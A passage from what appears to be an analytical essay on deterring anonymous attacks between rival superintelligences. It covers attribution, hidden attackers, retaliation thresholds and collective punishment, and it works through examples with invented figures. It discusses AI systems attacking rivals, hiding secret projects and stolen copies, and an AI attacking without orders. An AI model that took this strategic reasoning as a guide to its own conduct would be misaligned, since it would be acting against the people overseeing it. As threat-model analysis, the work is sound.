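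A stronger victim would find most attackers, and it might be able to stop them without threatening retaliation. But it would have trouble making its accusations credible, because weaker states couldn't check its reasoning and it could invent evidence they couldn't refute. An innocent party might therefore fear punishment however carefully it behaved, which would raise f, the risk run by those who don't attack. Such a victim, despite its excellent forensics, may deter attacks less well than one with moderate forensics that everyone can verify.

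| Conclusion | Does it depend on who is ahead? |
|---|---|
| A large attack leaves traces that the victim can read | Yes. It may fail against a much stronger attacker |
| Rehearsal defeats the victim's forensics | Yes. It fails if the victim has methods that the attacker can't anticipate |
| A false flag contains a contradiction that somebody will find | Yes. It is least likely when the forger is ahead |
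| Secret random checks catch some cheaters | Mostly not, while the encryption holds and the draw stays secret |
| A victim with fewer suspects needs less evidence | No, provided that the list is complete |
| Nobody can recover evidence that left no trace or copy | No |
| Identification alone doesn't deter an attacker that is out of reach | No |

The rivals may not know who is ahead, because one can be better at planning attacks without being better at hiding them. An attacker that wrongly believed it was ahead would repeat Beta's mistake from the second section and attack, thinking the victim's evidence was too weak to justify retaliation.

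## What if the victim does not know who all the possible attackers are?

In the earlier examples, the victim knew that the attacker was either Alpha or Beta. Its evidence about which one was guilty was uncertain, but better evidence could resolve that. A secret project would not be on the victim's list of suspects. Learning more about Alpha and Beta may then not help much, because the victim has no idea what a third party's attack would look like.

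### Why elimination stops working

Suppose the victim thinks Alpha and Beta are equally likely to be guilty, and Beta then hands over complete logs that prove its innocence. If there are no other possible attackers, Alpha did it. But if there was initially a 20 per cent chance that the attacker was someone the victim had never heard of, Alpha and Beta each started at 40 per cent, and clearing Beta raises the probability of Alpha's guilt only to 67 per cent. This is below the 75 per cent threshold used in earlier examples. Clearing Beta gives the victim enough confidence to punish Alpha only if the initial chance of an unknown attacker was no more than about one in seven.

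A longer list of suspects makes this worse. If there are ten equally likely suspects and a 10 per cent chance that the attacker is not on the list, then after investigators clear nine of them, the 10th is only 47 per cent likely to be guilty, and an unknown attacker is more likely.

Collecting more clues doesn't necessarily help either. A clue counts against Alpha only if it appears more often in Alpha's attacks than in other parties'. The victim can use past cases to estimate how often the clue appears in Beta's attacks, but it has no such cases for a party it doesn't know about. The software that matches engineered DNA to laboratories had the same problem with laboratories missing from its database.

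An attacker the victim does not know about is very safe, because others are blamed for its attacks. In the second section's example, Alpha and Beta each attacked 100 times in 1,000 months, and the evidence pointed to the right one 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a hidden third party, Gamma, also attacks 50 times, and the evidence points to Alpha after half of these attacks and to Beta after the rest. The evidence now points to Beta 125 times, and Beta is guilty in 80 of those cases, or 64 per cent.

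If the victim does not know that Gamma exists, it sees 250 attacks instead of 200 and concludes that Alpha and Beta have become more aggressive. It keeps punishing whichever of them the evidence points to, so an innocent party is punished for each of Gamma's attacks. If the victim realises that Gamma exists, it stops punishing Alpha and Beta until they attack more often. Fourteen attacks by Gamma, rather than 50, would be enough for this to happen. Gamma escapes punishment in both cases.

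This protection may not last. If Alpha and Beta can both prove their innocence, the victim learns that a third party exists and starts looking for it. A newcomer is therefore safest on its first attack, which gives it a reason to make that attack decisive.

### Witnesses the attacker can't count

The most detailed work on players who do not know who all the other players are concerns alien civilisations, not AI systems. Nobody has observed an alien civilisation, so applying this work to superintelligences means drawing an analogy between two things that may never exist. Much of it responds to Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), in which civilisations hide from each other and strike any they detect.

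In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) asks whether a civilisation that noticed humanity would destroy it as a precaution. He starts from the early Cold War, when some American planners wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had enough nuclear weapons to be a serious threat. The United States didn't attack, partly because it could not be sure of preventing retaliation. Korhonen argues that an attacker in space would be even less sure, because its information about the victim would be centuries old by the time its weapons arrived, and the victim might have founded colonies in the meantime.

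To escape punishment, Korhonen's attacker must find all the essential targets, hit them hard enough, and permanently destroy the ability of the victim and its allies to retaliate. There must also be no other civilisation able and willing to attack it pre-emptively after seeing what it has done. If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each of these four conditions, the chance that all hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5 per cent, which leaves an 18.5 per cent chance of being attacked in return. If it is 90 per cent sure of each, the chance of being attacked in return rises to 34 per cent. Korhonen assumes these confidence levels and leaves readers to judge whether a real attacker could reach them.

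He concludes that this uncertainty would deter rational attackers. Judging by what nuclear strategists consider unacceptable damage, he suggests that an expected loss of 1 to 10 per cent of everything the attacker has might be enough.

However, Korhonen's calculation does not account for attribution. He mentions that survivors might work out where the attack came from, but his figure of 18.5 per cent assumes that anyone left alive or watching would certainly strike back at the right party. If they identified the attacker only 60 per cent of the time, the risk of retaliation would fall to about 11 per cent. Under the first section's condition, and assuming no risk of punishing the innocent, the punishment would then have to be at least nine times the prize, rather than about five and a half times. The lower risk may still deter a civilisation that would be risking its existence for a little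 extra security.

Without unknown witnesses, the attacker's risk would be 14.3 per cent. They add only about four points if the attacker is 95 per cent confident that no such witness is watching and would respond. At 50 per cent confidence, the risk would rise to 57 per cent. The strength of this deterrent therefore depends heavily on the probability that such a witness exists and would respond, which nobody knows.

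Korhonen argues that an attacker has a reason to hold back if it doesn't know who all the witnesses might be. But a victim that doesn't know every possible attacker may punish the wrong party or nobody. Among hidden civilisations, both sides would have incomplete knowledge, and it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

### The dark forest with an open list

*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) models the problem mathematically. An agent that wants to survive as long as possible has located another nearby and can attack it, collaborate with it or do neither. No attack is certain to succeed, and news of an attack travels no faster than light. The roster of players is "open", meaning that no agent can be certain it knows of all the others. Agents that the first agent has not observed may attack it, attack the one it has located, or help it, and their choice may depend on what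 it does.

Suppose that one course of action, such as striking, is better if no hidden agent acts. Dam asks how likely hidden agents can be to act before that answer stops being reliable. Let w be the probability that one of them acts, and m the extra survival time that the better course gives if none does. Time runs in steps. Let a be the chance of surviving a step without an attack, and n the number of steps after the first. The course remains better, whatever else the agent believes about the hidden agents, exactly when

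w ≤ m / (m + a(n − 1))

The term a(n − 1) is an upper bound on how much better hidden agents could make the other course. For instance, they might attack the agent if it strikes and protect it if it doesn't. The formula closely resembles the retaliation threshold C / (B + C), with m as the benefit of being right and a(n − 1) as the loss from being wrong. Since m is always smaller than a(n − 1), the limit on w is below one half.

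In Dam's main example, the located agent is a known aggressor that will attack in every later step. Striking it gives an expected 2.63 steps of survival out of three, compared with 1.91 for doing neither. Even here, the case for striking is secure only if the chance that a hidden agent acts is at most 44.5 per cent.

| Case | Steps after the first | Highest safe probability that a hidden agent acts | The same, if hidden agents never help |
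|---|---|---|---|
| Striking a known aggressor | 2 | 44.5% | 47.1% |
| Striking a known aggressor | 6 | 39.8% | 47.3% |
| Striking a known aggressor | 200 | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Collaborating with a reliable partner | 60 | 45.9% | 85% |

The limit falls to 3.9 per cent because of the assumption that a hidden friend could keep the agent alive almost indefinitely. The limit is higher if hidden agents would respond later. In the six-step case, it rises from 39.8 to 76.8 per cent if no hidden agent is near enough to respond before the fifth later step. The results don't apply to an agent that knows that every course of action but one would destroy it.

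These limits are guarantees against the worst possible beliefs. Above them, striking may still be best for an agent that has good reason to expect hidden parties to stay out, or to attack regardless of what it does. Dam says only that a case for striking or for restraint fails if it rests on the located agent alone and there is an even chance that somebody else will act. It does not recommend either course.

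Hidden observers make attacking riskier in Korhonen's argument, but Dam proves that they can also make it safer. In one example, a strike reveals the striker to a weak hidden attacker, which attacks it before a much stronger hidden attacker would. The weak attacker succeeds only one time in ten, but this makes the striker slightly less likely to survive until the stronger attacker's turn. That is enough to make the stronger attacker use its only attack elsewhere. The striker survives for an average of 4.87 of seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it had neither struck nor revealed itself. The example is contrived, but it refutes the claim that hidden observers always make attacking riskier.

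Dam's agent knows exactly whom it would be striking and never has to work out who carried out an earlier attack. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, the victim is unsure who attacked but has a complete list of suspects. A victim of an anonymous attack by a hidden superintelligence would have to judge both whether Alpha was guilty and how parties it had never detected would respond if it punished Alpha.

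### Torres and Ćirković on a crowded cosmos

A colonised universe might have the same difficulty even if humanity were alone in it. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Torres, a writer on existential risks, argues that settlers on different worlds would evolve or engineer themselves into many species that couldn't understand or trust each other. No common government could keep the peace across such distances, since a message to a planet about 20 light years away takes about 20 years to arrive. That would leave deterrence, which Torres doubts would work.

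Attribution is the first reason Torres gives. There might be many billions of species, which would make it "incredibly hard to determine who initiated a first strike", and a threat to retaliate against an unidentified attacker isn't credible. The second reason is that weapons tend to develop faster than defences. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post that examines the longer journal article behind the Nautilus piece, traces the difficulty of deterrence to the weapons, the differences between species and poor communication, and doesn't mention attribution.

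Torres mainly describes a very long list of suspects, which is not quite the same as an incomplete one. A billion equally likely suspects would require far stronger evidence than the thousand in the previous section's example. But the suspects would not be equally likely, because most would be too far away to have any quarrel with the victim. A species that nobody had heard of is harder to deal with, and there could be many of them because news would take decades or centuries to arrive.

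Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies that interstellar war would hardly ever be worth fighting. Sending forces that far would be extremely difficult logistically, and defenders would have an overwhelming advantage. They could also destroy the resources the attacker wanted, while billions of undefended stars offered the same ones. He also expects beings who are no longer products of natural selection to lose much of their inherited aggression. "Thomas Hobbes in Space" similarly argues that isolated colonies with no shared resources have little to fight over.

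Ćirković does not discuss attribution. He doesn't strictly need to, because if attacking isn't worthwhile, no threat of punishment is needed to deter it. But his reply then depends on its claims about distance and abundance, and wherever those claims fail, it doesn't answer Torres's point about identifying attackers.

### What changes close to home

They largely fail on Earth. Rival superintelligences would share one planet's chips, energy and networks, and could reach each other in a fraction of a second. Ćirković himself argues that aggressors would find it much easier to reach their opponents on Earth than across the galaxy, and he calls delays of minutes or hours within the solar system trivial. In Dam's model, short delays also remove the most useful source of reassurance, because a hidden party could respond almost at once.

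Dam mentions that the question of whether to strike also arises on open networks of autonomous agents, but works out only the general model. On such networks the list of possible attackers could grow quickly. A government might run a secret project, or a thief might steal a copy of a model and run it elsewhere. An attack by a stolen copy would be worse for an innocent party than an attack by a complete stranger, because the copy's behavior would make the original look responsible, and the original's owner might not know that the copy existed.

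Settling the solar system could create more hiding places. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, suggests that distance might make some dangerous technologies safer by allowing largely insulated research facilities. The same insulation would help hide a project, so a victim might not know to include it among the possible attackers.

However, a superintelligence presumably needs a great deal of computing power, at least at first, and this makes it harder to hide. Someone has to supply the chips, and large data centres use electricity and give off heat. A large project on Earth also has neighbours who are looking for it, unlike a civilisation around a distant star, which can stay unnoticed without trying. This argument is weaker for a copy, which might need far less hardware to run than the original needed for training.

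Victims could also try to estimate how many projects they have missed, using the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose that two intelligence services work independently, and one knows of eight projects and the other of six, with four on both lists. The second service has found half of the first one's projects. If it has also found half of all projects, there are twelve in total. The services know of ten between them, so about two are missing. If all twelve were equally likely to attack, clearing nine of the ten known projects would leave three suspects, and the tenth would be only 33 per cent likely to be guilty. The true number of missing projects is probably higher, since a well-hidden project is hard for both services to find.

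The witnesses Korhonen describes seem more plausible near Earth than in space. He argues that when civilisations are closer together, more of them can see an attack. Governments, companies and rival AI systems already watch the same networks, so an attacker could not be sure that it had fooled them all. But an intrusion into a computer system is much less conspicuous than the destruction of a planet, and witnesses may not recognise what they are seeing.

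A witness also has to be willing to identify the attacker. A secret superintelligence that saw the attack could do so only by revealing that it existed and had been watching. The victim would then have good reason to suspect the witness, because it had been missing from the victim's list of possible attackers.

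## When is the evidence good enough to retaliate?

A victim may know who attacked it and still not retaliate. The calculation in the first section used a single factor for this, a generous 0.9 chance that the victim strikes back once it has identified the attacker. The victim may have no means left to retaliate, gain nothing by doing so, fail to convince the allies it needs, or have its own reasons to keep quiet. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from states and models of states, so it applies to superintelligences only by analogy.

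### Surviving the investigation

After an anonymous attack, the investigators, their records and the means of retaliation all have to survive until the investigation ends. The attacker can target whichever is weakest, and server logs are usually easier to destroy than weapons.

In the first section's example, the attacker expected to lose 4.86 for a prize worth 4. Suppose the investigators and the means of retaliation each have an independent 90 per cent chance of surviving the attack. The expected loss falls to 3.94, slightly less than the prize, so deterrence fails. If an ally can also investigate and retaliate, and its capacity for each is as likely to survive as the victim's, the chance that each job can still be done rises to 99 per cent and the expected loss recovers to 4.76.

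Deterrence also weakens when a victim loses strength while gathering evidence, whether it strikes at once or waits. Suppose a crippled victim loses a tenth of its remaining strength every day, while its confidence in the culprit's identity rises from 60 to 90 per cent over ten days. It can strike at once with all the force it has left, on evidence below the 75 per cent threshold used in earlier examples, or wait ten days and strike on good evidence with about a third of that force.

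A superintelligence might be especially exposed here because it would probably run its investigation and its retaliation from the same data centres, perhaps with copies of the same model. One power failure or software flaw could then stop both. Copies elsewhere would help only if they didn't share the flaw.

### Is it worth striking back afterwards?

Retaliation doesn't undo the harm, and it may bring more. Suppose that punishing the guilty party is worth 3 to the victim, but that the guilty party would then hit back and do damage worth 2. The net benefit is 1. If punishing an innocent party would leave the victim worse off by 3, the victim needs to be at least 75 per cent sure that it has the right party before it retaliates. If the guilty party could do damage worth 4 instead, the net benefit is negative, and retaliation isn't worthwhile even when the victim is certain who attacked. An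 attacker can arrange this by keeping a second, worse attack in reserve.

A lack of suitable targets has a similar effect. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, cite North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. The United States had nothing comparable to hit there, so it settled for publicly naming North Korea's government and imposing largely symbolic sanctions.

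Anger can still make people want revenge, but they seem to want it less after cyberattacks. In survey experiments about physical attacks, Americans are quick to support retaliation. But The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports survey evidence that Americans were highly sceptical of retaliating for the SolarWinds breach, even though politicians of both parties were calling for it.

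Support for retaliation falls further when the culprit is in doubt. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey in which 2,025 people compared pairs of imaginary attacks on the United States. In one, intelligence sources might be 70 per cent certain that China was responsible, and in the other, 40 per cent certain that it was the United Kingdom. The scenarios also varied the form of retaliation and the risk of escalation. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) reports from this survey that lower certainty reduced support, but that the effect depended on the suspect and the respondent's politics. If people want less proof against a rival than against a friend, an attacker who forges evidence has another reason to implicate a rival.

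The political scientists Hedgecock and Sukin ran a similar experiment for *Responding to uncertainty*, and argue that support for retaliation depends more on an attack's covertness, meaning how certain the attribution is and when it is made, than on the type of weapon or the amount of damage. All these respondents answered questions about attacks that had done them little or no harm, and they might ask for less proof after a long blackout.

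### Showing the proof

A victim that wants help, or wants its response to look like punishment rather than aggression, has to persuade others that it has identified the attacker. After the Sony attack, outside experts doubted that North Korea was responsible until the FBI produced more evidence. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, mention the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities. Iran denied involvement despite video evidence, while its allies in Yemen, the Houthi rebels, claimed responsibility, which gave any government that preferred not to confront Iran someone else to blame.

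Disagreement within the attacked country can do the same damage. *Assessing the publics threshold for war over cybersecurity* describes the response to Russia's interference in the 2016 American election. President Obama and leading Republican senators wanted aggressive measures, while Donald Trump, then president-elect, suggested that Russia's role was unclear and that retaliation was inappropriate.

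Secrecy makes it harder for a victim to persuade its allies. Sukin and Hedgecock explain that publishing the evidence may draw attention to unpatched software flaws or reveal how the victim detects intruders. A victim that is privately 95 per cent sure who attacked it may therefore be able to show its allies only enough to make them 60 per cent sure. Publishing everything might persuade them but make the next attacker harder to catch. If the chance of attribution fell from 0.6 to 0.4 as a result, the first section's threat would no longer deter.

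An attacker can't see the evidence its victim keeps secret. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* points out that attackers can't be highly confident of staying hidden, and argues that this risk of exposure makes deterrence in cyberspace possible. The risk may be enough to deter an attacker when the victim can act alone, but not when the victim needs its allies' consent.

### Putting retaliation to a vote

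No group of states jointly holds nuclear weapons and the authority to fire them. Even in NATO, the United States keeps control of the American weapons stationed in Europe. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, asks how such a group would best decide whether to fire, and treats the group's voting rule as a test that sorts real attacks from false ones. The model is theoretical, and its probabilities are invented.

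Each member votes for or against retaliation. After a real attack, it votes in favour with probability p. If the suspect didn't attack, it still votes in favour with probability q, because it has mistaken an accident for an attack or blamed the wrong party. When n members have equal votes and equal p, the chance that at least t of them vote to strike is

R = Σ (n choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = t to n

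The chance of wrongful retaliation, F, is the same sum with q in place of p. R and F correspond to h and f, the first section's risks for the guilty and the innocent. One of Aambø's examples has four members, p = 0.75 and q = 0.1, which gives the first three columns of figures below. The last column also assumes, separately from that example, that only one suspected attack in ten is real.

| Votes needed | Retaliation after a real attack (R) | Wrongful retaliation (F) | R − F | Share of retaliation that hits a guilty party |
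|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.6% | 34.4% | 0.65 | 24% |
| 2 of 4 | 94.9% | 5.2% | 0.90 | 67% |
| 3 of 4 | 73.8% | 0.4% | 0.73 | 96% |
| 4 of 4 | 31.6% | 0.01% | 0.32 | over 99% |

With a punishment of 10 and a prize of 4, every rule here deters attacks except unanimity, which NATO normally uses for its common decisions. Because any member can block retaliation, unanimity almost never punishes the innocent, but it also spares the guilty too often to deter them.

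Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes in 14 settings with different values of p and q. Equal votes did best overall, with an average 93 per cent chance that a real attack would attract more support than a false alarm. Giving extra weight to members with better technology or intelligence did about as well. Leaving the decision to one country did worst, averaging 72 per cent, and in one setting it was worse than chance. The best threshold for equal votes was usually two out of four. Aambø calls this the majority rule, although by the paper's own definition a majority of four is three. Outside one setting where the votes were nearly random, the two-vote threshold led to retaliation after 92 per cent of real attacks and in 12 per cent of cases without an attack.

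Aambø uses the 92 per cent figure to calculate that an attack is worthwhile only if the prize is at least about 11.5 times the punishment. This is too optimistic for a struggle over superintelligence, because it assumes that retaliation also takes the prize away. If the attacker keeps the prize, the first section's condition applies, and deterrence fails once the prize is worth more than 0.8 times the punishment.

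The preference for two votes also depends on treating a missed attack and a wrongful strike as equally bad, however rare real attacks are. In the last column of the table, only 67 per cent of retaliation under the two-vote rule hits a guilty party. A coalition that wanted to be 75 per cent sure would need three votes.

Aambø assumes that members vote honestly and make independent mistakes, but admits that this independence is highly unlikely in practice. Allies share intelligence, and if all four relied on the same report, their votes would be no more informative than one vote, and R − F would be 0.65 under any voting rule. Allies who asked the same AI model to examine the evidence would have this problem even if they never spoke to each other. The probability p also depends on both belief and willingness to retaliate, since a member that accepts the accusation may still vote against retaliation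 because it fears a counterstrike.

### Knowing the culprit and saying nothing

Edwards and colleagues built the "blame game", a model of why victims sometimes tolerate attacks they could attribute. "Blame" covers anything from a public accusation to a counterattack. It hurts only a "vulnerable" attacker, one that the victim can hit back or seriously embarrass. An attacker may be invulnerable because nobody can definitively trace its work, or because the victim has no response it is willing to use. A "knowledgeable" victim can tell whether its attacker is vulnerable.

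| What the victim knows | When it assigns blame |
|---|---|
| The attacker is vulnerable | Always |
| The attacker is not vulnerable | Only if silence costs more than an empty accusation (N > c) |
| It can't tell | If the chance that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds (C − n) / (g + C) |

In the last row, g is the victim's gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is its loss from blaming an invulnerable one, and n is its loss from staying silent, such as public anger at a government that does nothing. (N and c replace n and C for a victim that knows whether the attacker is vulnerable.) When n = 0, the formula has the same form as the retaliation threshold in the second section. With g = 1 and C = 3, an uncertain victim then needs to be 75 per cent sure that the attacker is vulnerable before blaming it. When n = 1, it needs to be only 50 per cent sure. Public outrage makes a government act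 on weaker evidence, so a third party that wanted a war could try to provoke that outrage.

An invulnerable attacker always attacks. A vulnerable attacker compares its gain, G, with its loss from blame, l. If the victim is ready to assign blame, the attacker attacks only when G exceeds l. If the victim would assign blame only when knowledgeable, the attacker holds back when it thinks the chance that the victim is knowledgeable is above G / l. With a gain of 4 and a loss of 10, it holds back when it thinks that chance is above 40 per cent.

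In 2007 Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, and Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack or blame Israel. Edwards and colleagues reason that Syria knew who was responsible, couldn't respond effectively, and would have looked weak if it had accused Israel and then done nothing. When China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan to obtain the release of a fishing boat captain, Japan did not accuse China directly, and they explain its restraint in the same way. Iran's initial silence about Stuxnet would also make sense if it thought the attackers were out of reach. After the theft of the Democratic Party's emails in 2016, by contrast, public pressure grew until the American government blamed Russia, although Obama doubted that shaming would work.

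These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Nobody measured how much staying silent hurt Syria, so if Syria had accused Israel, one could have made the model fit that too by assuming that silence would have hurt more.

Edwards and colleagues conclude from their model that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution, which weakens the hope that better forensics will restore deterrence. Better attribution changes nothing against an invulnerable attacker, and a vulnerable one responds mainly to the size of the gain and the loss. But the researchers think peace would be more stable if both sides improved their attribution. A party that can't identify its attackers expects to be a target, so it may attack first. A superintelligence therefore has reason to worry about a rival with poor forensics, and perhaps even to help it improve them.

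### Denials that nobody believes

Israel did not acknowledge the 2007 strike for more than a decade. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, treat this silence as an example of "implausible deniability", in which observers know who acted but the culprit won't admit it. In their account, Israel wanted to show Iran its resolve, which it could do only if its denials were unconvincing. Meanwhile, Syria faced no official claim that it had to answer.

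British officials drew a related distinction in the 1960s. An operation was "untraceable" if nobody could prove that Britain was behind it, and "deniable" if ministers could still deny involvement despite arguable evidence. Britain's secret campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen was plainly visible to Egypt, whose president, Nasser, sent the people running it a Christmas card.

Cormac and Aldrich argue that both sides often have an interest in keeping up the pretence, because an open admission would create pressure to escalate. In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria, and the lack of official acknowledgement helped defuse a possible crisis. The pretence has dangers too. British raids in Indonesia failed as a warning partly because news spread poorly within the Indonesian army. An aggressor can make a series of gains too small to be worth a war,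 and exploit the time an alliance needs to agree on what happened. Rumours of hidden plots can also raise tension beyond anyone's control. Cormac and Aldrich acknowledge that this history leaves out operations that stayed completely secret.

Sukin and Hedgecock used survey experiments with cadets at the US Military Academy to test whether deniability limits escalation. The experiments described attacks by states or proxy groups, using cyber or conventional means. The cadets were more likely to favour a response more severe than the attack itself when the attack was deniable, but the responses they chose were milder than those they chose after an undeniable attack. Sukin and Hedgecock attribute this to deniable attacks starting low on the escalation ladder, where moving up is relatively easy, so a victim can escalate and still remain near the bottom.

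Retaliation against deniable attacks may deter less than retaliation against open ones, even if it is more frequent, because it is milder. Suppose that an open attack brings retaliation half the time and does 10 units of damage to the attacker, while a deniable attack brings it 70 per cent of the time and does 5. The attacker expects to lose 5 units from an open attack and 3.5 from a deniable one, so if it stood to gain 4, it would attack only when it could deny responsibility. Deniability would protect it even if everyone knew it was responsible. These figures are invented, and the cadets' responses may differ from those of people who decide national policy.

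### What would superintelligence change?

A superintelligent investigator would shorten the time a victim must survive before knowing whom to strike, but the attacker would also work faster. If both became a hundred times faster, the victim would be in the same position, and humans would have less time to check the investigator's conclusion.

A superintelligence might help more when the evidence is secret. After identifying a culprit from an intercepted message, it could search for public evidence that supported the same conclusion, much as a CrowdStrike researcher used a hacker's photo albums. The victim could publish that evidence and keep the intercept secret. Allies would still have to judge whether the public evidence was genuine.

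The motive to retaliate could weaken. A system that felt no anger and answered to no public would be less likely to retaliate against its own interest, so its threats would be less believable unless it had the kind of checkable commitment discussed in the second section. In the blame game, it might lose almost nothing by staying silent, so it would need stronger evidence to blame anyone and would never blame an attacker it knew it couldn't hurt.

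Denials might become more believable, because after the accidents of 2026 others would have to take seriously a government's claim that its AI system had attacked without orders. Two superintelligences with no public to satisfy might not need this excuse to avoid a war, but states commanding them would still find it useful. An attacker could use it to try to escape punishment, and a victim could use it to justify not retaliating.

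## Can an attacker be deterred without being identified?

A victim that must identify its attacker before responding depends on evidence that may never turn up. It can instead make attacks fail regardless of who launches them, punish everyone who might be responsible, hold owners accountable for whatever their machines do, or arrange in advance for evidence to exist. Each option avoids part of the attribution problem, but some of it usually returns in another form. The real cases in this section involve today's AI agents and the governments trying to manage them, and the arithmetic uses invented numbers.

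### Making attacks fail

Deterrence by denial doesn't need a culprit. If an attack costs k to mount and succeeds with probability s, it pays only when

s × g > k

With a prize g of 4 and a cost of 1, the defender has to keep the chance of success below 25 per cent.

Ordinary defences and redundancy both lower s. Suppose an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of destroying any one site and must destroy three to get what it wants. If the attempts are independent, it succeeds 22 per cent of the time, which is too rarely to make the attack worthwhile. But if the three sites run the same flawed software, one discovery may open all of them and return the chance of success to 60 per cent. Quick recovery lowers g. Suppose the prize of 4 comes from putting a rival out of action for 40 days, with each day worth the same. If the rival recovers in eight days, the attacker gains only 0.8, which is less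 than the cost of the attack even if it always succeeds.

Denial also avoids the question of whether a disease outbreak was an attack. Vaccines and clean indoor air protect people from both natural and deliberate outbreaks, so a government can invest in them without determining what caused the last pandemic.

Partial defences can also make a weak threat of punishment strong enough to deter. In the first section, deterrence failed when the chance of attribution fell to 0.4, because the attacker expected to lose only 3.24 for a prize worth 4. If the victim stops one attack in five and punishes failed attempts as well, the prize is worth only 3.2 on average, slightly less than the expected loss, so the threat narrowly deters the attacker.

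The weakness of denial is that an unidentified attacker can try again. Suppose the prize is worth 4 and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success. If an attempt costs 1, it isn't worth making. If AI agents cut the cost to 0.01, an attacker can keep trying until it succeeds, which takes 20 attempts on average and costs it 0.2. To deter the attacker by denial alone, the defender would have to reduce the chance of success to 0.25 per cent. A very large prize also makes unlikely attempts worthwhile. A rival that valued permanent dominance at 1,000 would pay 1 for a one-in-500 chance of achieving it.

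Attackers already use AI to automate every stage of an intrusion, according to US National Security Agency (NSA) guidance summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). The agency recommends keeping an inventory of what is on a network, dividing the network into sections, requiring more than a password to log in, and installing security fixes, but concedes that these measures don't block every route in.

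Installing fixes quickly can itself cause outages. In November 2026 a string of outages hit the United States, grounding flights nationwide and disrupting banks, Microsoft's services and the NSA's classified network. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that these were separate failures related to maintenance and "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack". The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) relays a report, based on two unnamed sources, that most of the outages seemed to come from a rush to fix software flaws with AI. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, thought that so many failures in a few days were too coincidental, and wanted a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation.

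Clayton was probably right, but Schumer's suspicion was also reasonable. In *'What the hell is going on?'*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI finds more flaws. Hurried repairs cause the kind of breakdown that a saboteur would want to imitate. A country that rushes to patch its systems may keep out more intruders but become worse at telling sabotage from accidents, and more likely to accuse somebody of an attack that never happened.

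### Punishing every suspect

A victim that can't tell which suspect is guilty could punish them all. Suppose it notices every attack and always carries out this threat. A suspect that attacks is then certain to lose c. A suspect that holds back still loses c if somebody else attacks, which happens with probability λ. Holding back is the better choice when

(1 − λ) × c > g

This is the first section's condition with h = 1 and f = λ. Suppose the punishment is 10 and the prize is 4. At λ = 0.1, attacking adds 9 to the attacker's expected loss, which is more than the prize, so the threat works. At λ = 0.7, attacking adds only 3, and the threat fails. The limit is λ = 0.6, where the added loss equals the prize.

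A long list of suspects reaches that limit quickly. In the table, every other suspect has an independent 10 per cent chance of attacking during the period.

| Other suspects | λ | (1 − λ) × c | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 9.0 | holds |
| 4 | 0.34 | 6.6 | holds |
| 8 | 0.57 | 4.3 | holds |
| 9 | 0.61 | 3.9 | fails |

Accidents also count towards λ if the victim mistakes them for attacks. With only one other suspect but a 60 per cent chance of such an accident, λ is 0.64 and deterrence fails. Deterrence could therefore fail between two careful superpowers with unreliable AI agents, just as it could among ten aggressive ones.

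All this assumes that the victim punishes each suspect at most once. If it imposed a separate loss of 10 on every suspect after each attack, an attacker would add 10 to its own losses whatever the others did, and λ would drop out of the condition. Repeatable sanctions therefore suit collective punishment better than destruction, which a suspect can suffer only once. But sanctions against every major power at once would also hurt the victim, perhaps more than the attack did.

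The threat is hard to believe anyway. Take a victim that gains 1 from punishing a guilty party and loses 3 from punishing an innocent one, which gives the usual threshold of 75 per cent. If it punishes two suspects knowing that only one is guilty, it ends up 2 worse off than if it had done nothing. It would carry out the threat only if it had committed itself beforehand. International law is another obstacle, because the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001 permit countermeasures only against the state that committed the wrong.

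If the victim punishes all five suspects for an attack that one of them committed, four suffer for something they didn't do. If the suspects are countries, their populations suffer too. The policy also endangers the victim, because once somebody has attacked, every innocent suspect faces Schelling's threat without assurance: it will be punished even though it held back. Its best remaining move may be to disable the victim's forces before they strike. One anonymous attack could therefore leave the victim at war with several parties that had wanted peace.

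One advantage of collective punishment is that it gives innocent suspects a strong reason to find the culprit. They may hold evidence that the victim can't reach, such as intercepted messages or records of their own machines. A victim could try to use this by threatening to punish all the suspects unless they open their records by a certain date. But the same threat also gives each suspect a reason to invent evidence against someone else.

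A party missing from the list of suspects gains most from collective punishment, because it runs no risk and the victim punishes its competitors for it. If it valued the damage to each of five rivals at 1, its gain from attacking would rise from 4 to 9. Collective punishment therefore depends on a complete list of suspects, which nobody could guarantee in a world with secret projects and stolen copies.

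### Making owners answer for their machines

In a 2006 article, *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe*, the former American diplomat Robert Gallucci proposed another rule for nuclear terrorism. The United States would threaten to retaliate against a state whose nuclear material ended up in a terrorist's bomb, even if the state had lost the material through carelessness. Investigators would have to trace the material to its source, but they wouldn't have to show that anybody had meant to hand it over. Gallucci hoped the threat would make states guard their stocks better.

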